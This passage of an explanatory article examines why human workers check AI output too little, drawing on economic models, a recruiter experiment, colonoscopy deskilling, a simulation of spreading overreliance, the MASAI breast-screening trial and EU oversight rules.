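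The worker knows how accurate the AI is, and she gains by giving up 0.70 in successes to save 1.25 in effort. The institution values those lost successes at 1.30 and its share of the saved effort at only 0.38. Once she has delegated, the institution would want her to check with full effort, which would raise its payoff to 6.86. It would do even better if she went back to working by hand.

The worker switches to the AI once it is right more than 66.1% of the time, but the institution gains from the switch only if the AI is right at least 73.6% of the time. Between those figures, the institution would be better off without the AI. Its payoff drops to about 5.2 just after she switches, then rises as the AI improves further. A more accurate AI can therefore lower the institution's payoff, mainly because it leads people to stop doing the work themselves.

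The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in direct proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so if delegating one task makes her slightly better off, delegating all of them makes her better off still. A tiny change in her own abilities can also cause an abrupt switch. The table compares workers who differ only in checking ability, when the AI is right 65% of the time and C is again 1.25.

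| Checking ability (α) | Worker's best choice | AI errors she notices | Tasks done right | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Work by hand | – | 75% | 3.25 | 7.13 |
| 0.26 | Delegate, check with effort 0.57 | 23% | 71% | 3.27 | 6.26 |
| 0.80 | Delegate, check with effort 0.80 | 56% | 80% | 4.12 | 8.41 |

The institution does worse with the worker whose checking ability is 0.26 than with the one whose ability is 0.24. Her slightly better checking makes delegating to the AI just attractive enough for her, but she still lets through most of its errors. The institution gains from a worker's use of the AI only when her checking ability is above about 0.38.

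A slow worker, for whom doing the task costs more than 1.40, delegates to the 65% AI no matter how badly she checks. As her checking ability rises, she starts checking its work, and with these formulas her checking effort rises gradually from almost nothing. Huang and colleagues show that this change can also be abrupt if a little checking finds almost no errors. In another version of their model, delegating gets increasingly awkward as the delegated share of the work grows. Some workers then delegate only part of the work, but the institution can still be worse off.

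The model covers one worker and one task at a time. Her checking ability never changes, she never objects to correct work, and she learns nothing from one task that helps with the next. Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make the switches visible, so the model shows that a better AI can harm an institution this way, but not how often it does.

They also show how to fit the model to data, using a radiologist from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They assume that her checking time was optimal and work out how much she must have cared about accuracy. They find that getting a case right, rather than wrong, was worth about 77 minutes of her time. This method can't test whether she checked rationally, because it would also have treated a radiologist who checked for half as long as rational, just less concerned about accuracy.

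### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans had suggested a similar conflict earlier, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argued that a better AI may lead people to put in less effort, so an organisation that needs their effort may benefit from investing less in the AI's reliability. The institution loses in their argument because people stop finding things out for themselves, whereas in Huang and colleagues' example it loses because the worker stops doing a task that she does better than the AI.

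*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) presents a simple model of this and tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and works out the chance that the candidate is suitable. She can follow the AI, or review the candidate carefully at a cost of C and be sure of the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, she should review only candidates whose chance of being suitable is between C and 1 − C.

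Suppose half the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she reviews 80% of the candidates and decides correctly on 99.0% of all candidates. With one that is right 85% of the time, she reviews only 49%, and her accuracy falls to 98.4%. Her payoff, which takes her effort into account, rises from 0.91 to 0.94, but an employer who cares only about accuracy does slightly worse. In this model, her decisions are perfect with a useless AI, because she reviews everybody, and with a perfect AI, so accuracy is lowest somewhere in between.

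The dip is so clear because, in the model, a careful review always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that if reviews were imperfect, a very good AI would lead to better decisions than a useless one, though accuracy could still dip at levels of AI quality in between.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that had also tested people's mathematics. The recruiters had to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could compare their decisions with the test scores. They had a financial incentive to choose well. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time or one right about 75% of the time, and told them which they had. The software recorded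 which parts of each application they opened and how long they took.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time and effort on the résumés and followed the AI less automatically than those with the 85% AI. They also became better at working with it over the session. Dell'Acqua reports that they made more accurate assessments too, and that experienced recruiters accounted for these differences. With the better AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones. He concludes that a firm may get better decisions from its staff by giving them a worse AI.

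However, the difference in accuracy was small. In the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated the following figures from the paper's regression results.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Lower quality | 75% | 75.4% |
| Higher quality | 85% | 74.4% |

If the recruiters with the better AI had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time. Their actual accuracy was about what they would have achieved by letting the AI decide on one candidate in six, chosen at random, and judging the rest without help. So they relied on the AI too little for this task, even though they worked less hard than the other group. On these figures, an employer should let the 85% AI decide alone and has no reason to buy the 75% one.

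Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He says the measure highlighted in the preregistration combined the recruiters' decisions with their confidence, and on that measure the difference between the two groups was only just significant, after some additional controls. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed in wording as well as percentages. One had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some", so we can't tell whether the recruiters responded to the percentages or the wording.

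The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people work less hard beside a better AI, but only weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. A résumé also gives a recruiter little information about mathematical ability. The lost effort should matter more in jobs where the worker knows important things that the AI doesn't.

### Lost skill and other people's example

A worker deciding whether to check a single form can easily overlook how skipping the check affects her skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework for human oversight, describes this as a dilemma, because using AI gives people less practice at the work they need to understand to oversee the AI.

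The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

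This was an observational study, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have kept their skill but concentrated less when the AI was off. Still, a drop of six percentage points in a few months is large, and no calculation about a single patient would include it.

By Huang and colleagues' numbers, a worker who uses the 70% AI and has a checking ability of 0.4 gives the institution a payoff of 7.90. If lack of practice reduces her ability to 0.25, the payoff falls to 6.96, which is less than the 7.13 the institution would get if she worked by hand. The institution could therefore gain from the AI for the first year and lose from it later, even if the AI doesn't change. Losing skill also hurts the worker's career, but she may be in a different job by the time the institution needs that skill.

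Low checking may also spread from one person to another. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. They update their beliefs about the AI as they go. Those who check an answer learn whether it was right, while those who don't check form a vaguer and more favorable impression.

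When the simulated people only learned from each other's experiences, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but the average amount of checking barely changed. Biswas then made accepting an answer unchecked more attractive to people whose contacts had just done so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, strengthening this influence reduced the share of answers that people checked from 29% to 0.2%. The decline was gradual, so a manager might not notice it.

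Biswas didn't calibrate the simulation to data, and the result follows fairly directly from the assumption that people like to do what their contacts do. The assumption is plausible, though. A clerk who approves forms unread in an office where everybody does the same is unlikely to be singled out for blame when a mistake is found. Missing a mistake therefore does her less harm, while the harm to the office is no smaller.

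### Cutting back on purpose

An institution can also choose to check less and test what happens. The largest example is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Radiologists in this group could also see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the standard group.

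The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They include the cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the researchers had set out to show that the AI group's rate was less than 20% higher, and the interval just excludes an increase that large. Screening also caught more of the cancers in the AI group (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with no more false alarms.

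Many radiologists in an ordinary clinic might likewise give low-risk scans less attention after seeing a reassuring score. Unlike the institution in the trial, theirs wouldn't know which scans had received less attention or how many cancers were missed as a result, and it would have no comparison group. The trial supports dropping the second reading of low-risk scans with this AI, in this kind of screening programme. Because a human still read every mammogram, the trial doesn't show that a single radiologist can safely read less carefully, or that no radiologist is needed.

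As a simple test, the office could randomly assign half the forms that the software passes to a thirty-second check by the clerk and the rest to a two-minute check, then have a colleague recheck a sample of both. If the thirty-second checks let through few extra mistakes, the office could adopt them as policy without having to decide whether the clerk is loafing.

### Changing what the worker has at stake

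When the worker's stakes are too low, the obvious remedy is to raise them. Huang and colleagues consider a bonus that the institution pays out of its own gains each time a task succeeds. Without a bonus, a slightly slower worker, for whom doing the task by hand costs 1.45, accepts the 65% AI's work unchecked because its lower accuracy costs her only 1.40. A bonus of 1 for each success raises the cost of that lower accuracy to 1.50, so she goes back to working by hand. The institution's payoff, net of the bonus, rises from 4.9 to 6.3.

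But the same bonus is wasted on the worker from the earlier example, who was working by hand anyway, and it reduces the institution's payoff from 7.1 to 6.4. Once the AI is right 70% of the time, the institution would need to pay her a bonus of 11 to keep her working by hand, far more than it would gain. A better AI makes it more expensive to motivate people by rewarding results, because their effort affects the results less.

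The institution can instead reward checking directly or make it easier. The table shows the effect of each change when the worker has a checking ability of 0.1 and uses the 70% AI. If she worked by hand, the institution's payoff would be 7.13.

| Change | Her checking effort | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 6.20 |
| Pay her 0.61 per unit of checking effort | 1 | 6.24 |
| Halve the cost of checking | 0.27 | 6.45 |
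| Train her until her checking ability is 0.4 | 0.61 | 7.90 |

Paying a poor checker to try harder achieves almost nothing, because she misses most errors even at full effort. Training her helps far more, although the table omits the cost of training. Huang and colleagues likewise find that an institution can usually bring a worker up to a required standard for less money by improving her checking than by making her faster at the task, if each unit of improvement costs the same for both.

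The institution also has to observe effort in order to reward it, which is difficult. The students in the circuit-board experiment kept uncovering the boards whether or not they were paying attention. If an office rewards time spent on each form, a clerk may leave each one open for two minutes without checking it. Rewarding her for catching seeded errors would be better, since she has to look properly to find them.

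In Biswas's simulation, making checking easier was the least effective remedy. The simulated population initially checked 4% of answers. Reducing the effort of checking by three-quarters raised this to only 12%, while making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%. The comparison is unfair, because the simulated reward for joining others in checking was as large as the value of a right answer and more than three times as strong as the pull towards not checking. It is therefore weak evidence for changing the culture before buying better tools. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis, the effort of checking influenced overreliance more than any other factor tested when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard.

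### What a duty of oversight asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An employer subject to such a duty can't simply let workers decide how much checking is worth their while, but that doesn't mean workers have to check everything.

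*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks sufficiently. Its measure of oversight is the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, not the hours spent checking. By this standard, a clerk who opens every form without taking anything in provides no oversight, whereas the AI group in MASAI had effective oversight with 44% fewer readings.

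The framework also divides oversight into several layers. A clerk who corrects individual forms belongs to the real-time layer. People in the systemic layer look at results over weeks or months and can retrain the AI or redesign the task, and a compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. If the office lets the clerk check less, somebody in the systemic layer has to keep measuring the errors that get through.

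Adding people doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers applied their framework to an example from hiring, they found that two people were assigned to oversee the same system and that each might leave the work to the other.

Overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act on what they find, and a practical way to do so.

The institution may itself cause people to check too little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly, and of overseers who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues limit the worker's time in their model, some workers who would rather do the task by hand no longer can, so they accept the AI's work unchecked.

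Checking 1,000 forms for two minutes each takes 33 hours. If the office allows the clerk nine hours a month for this work, it has limited her to just over thirty seconds per form.
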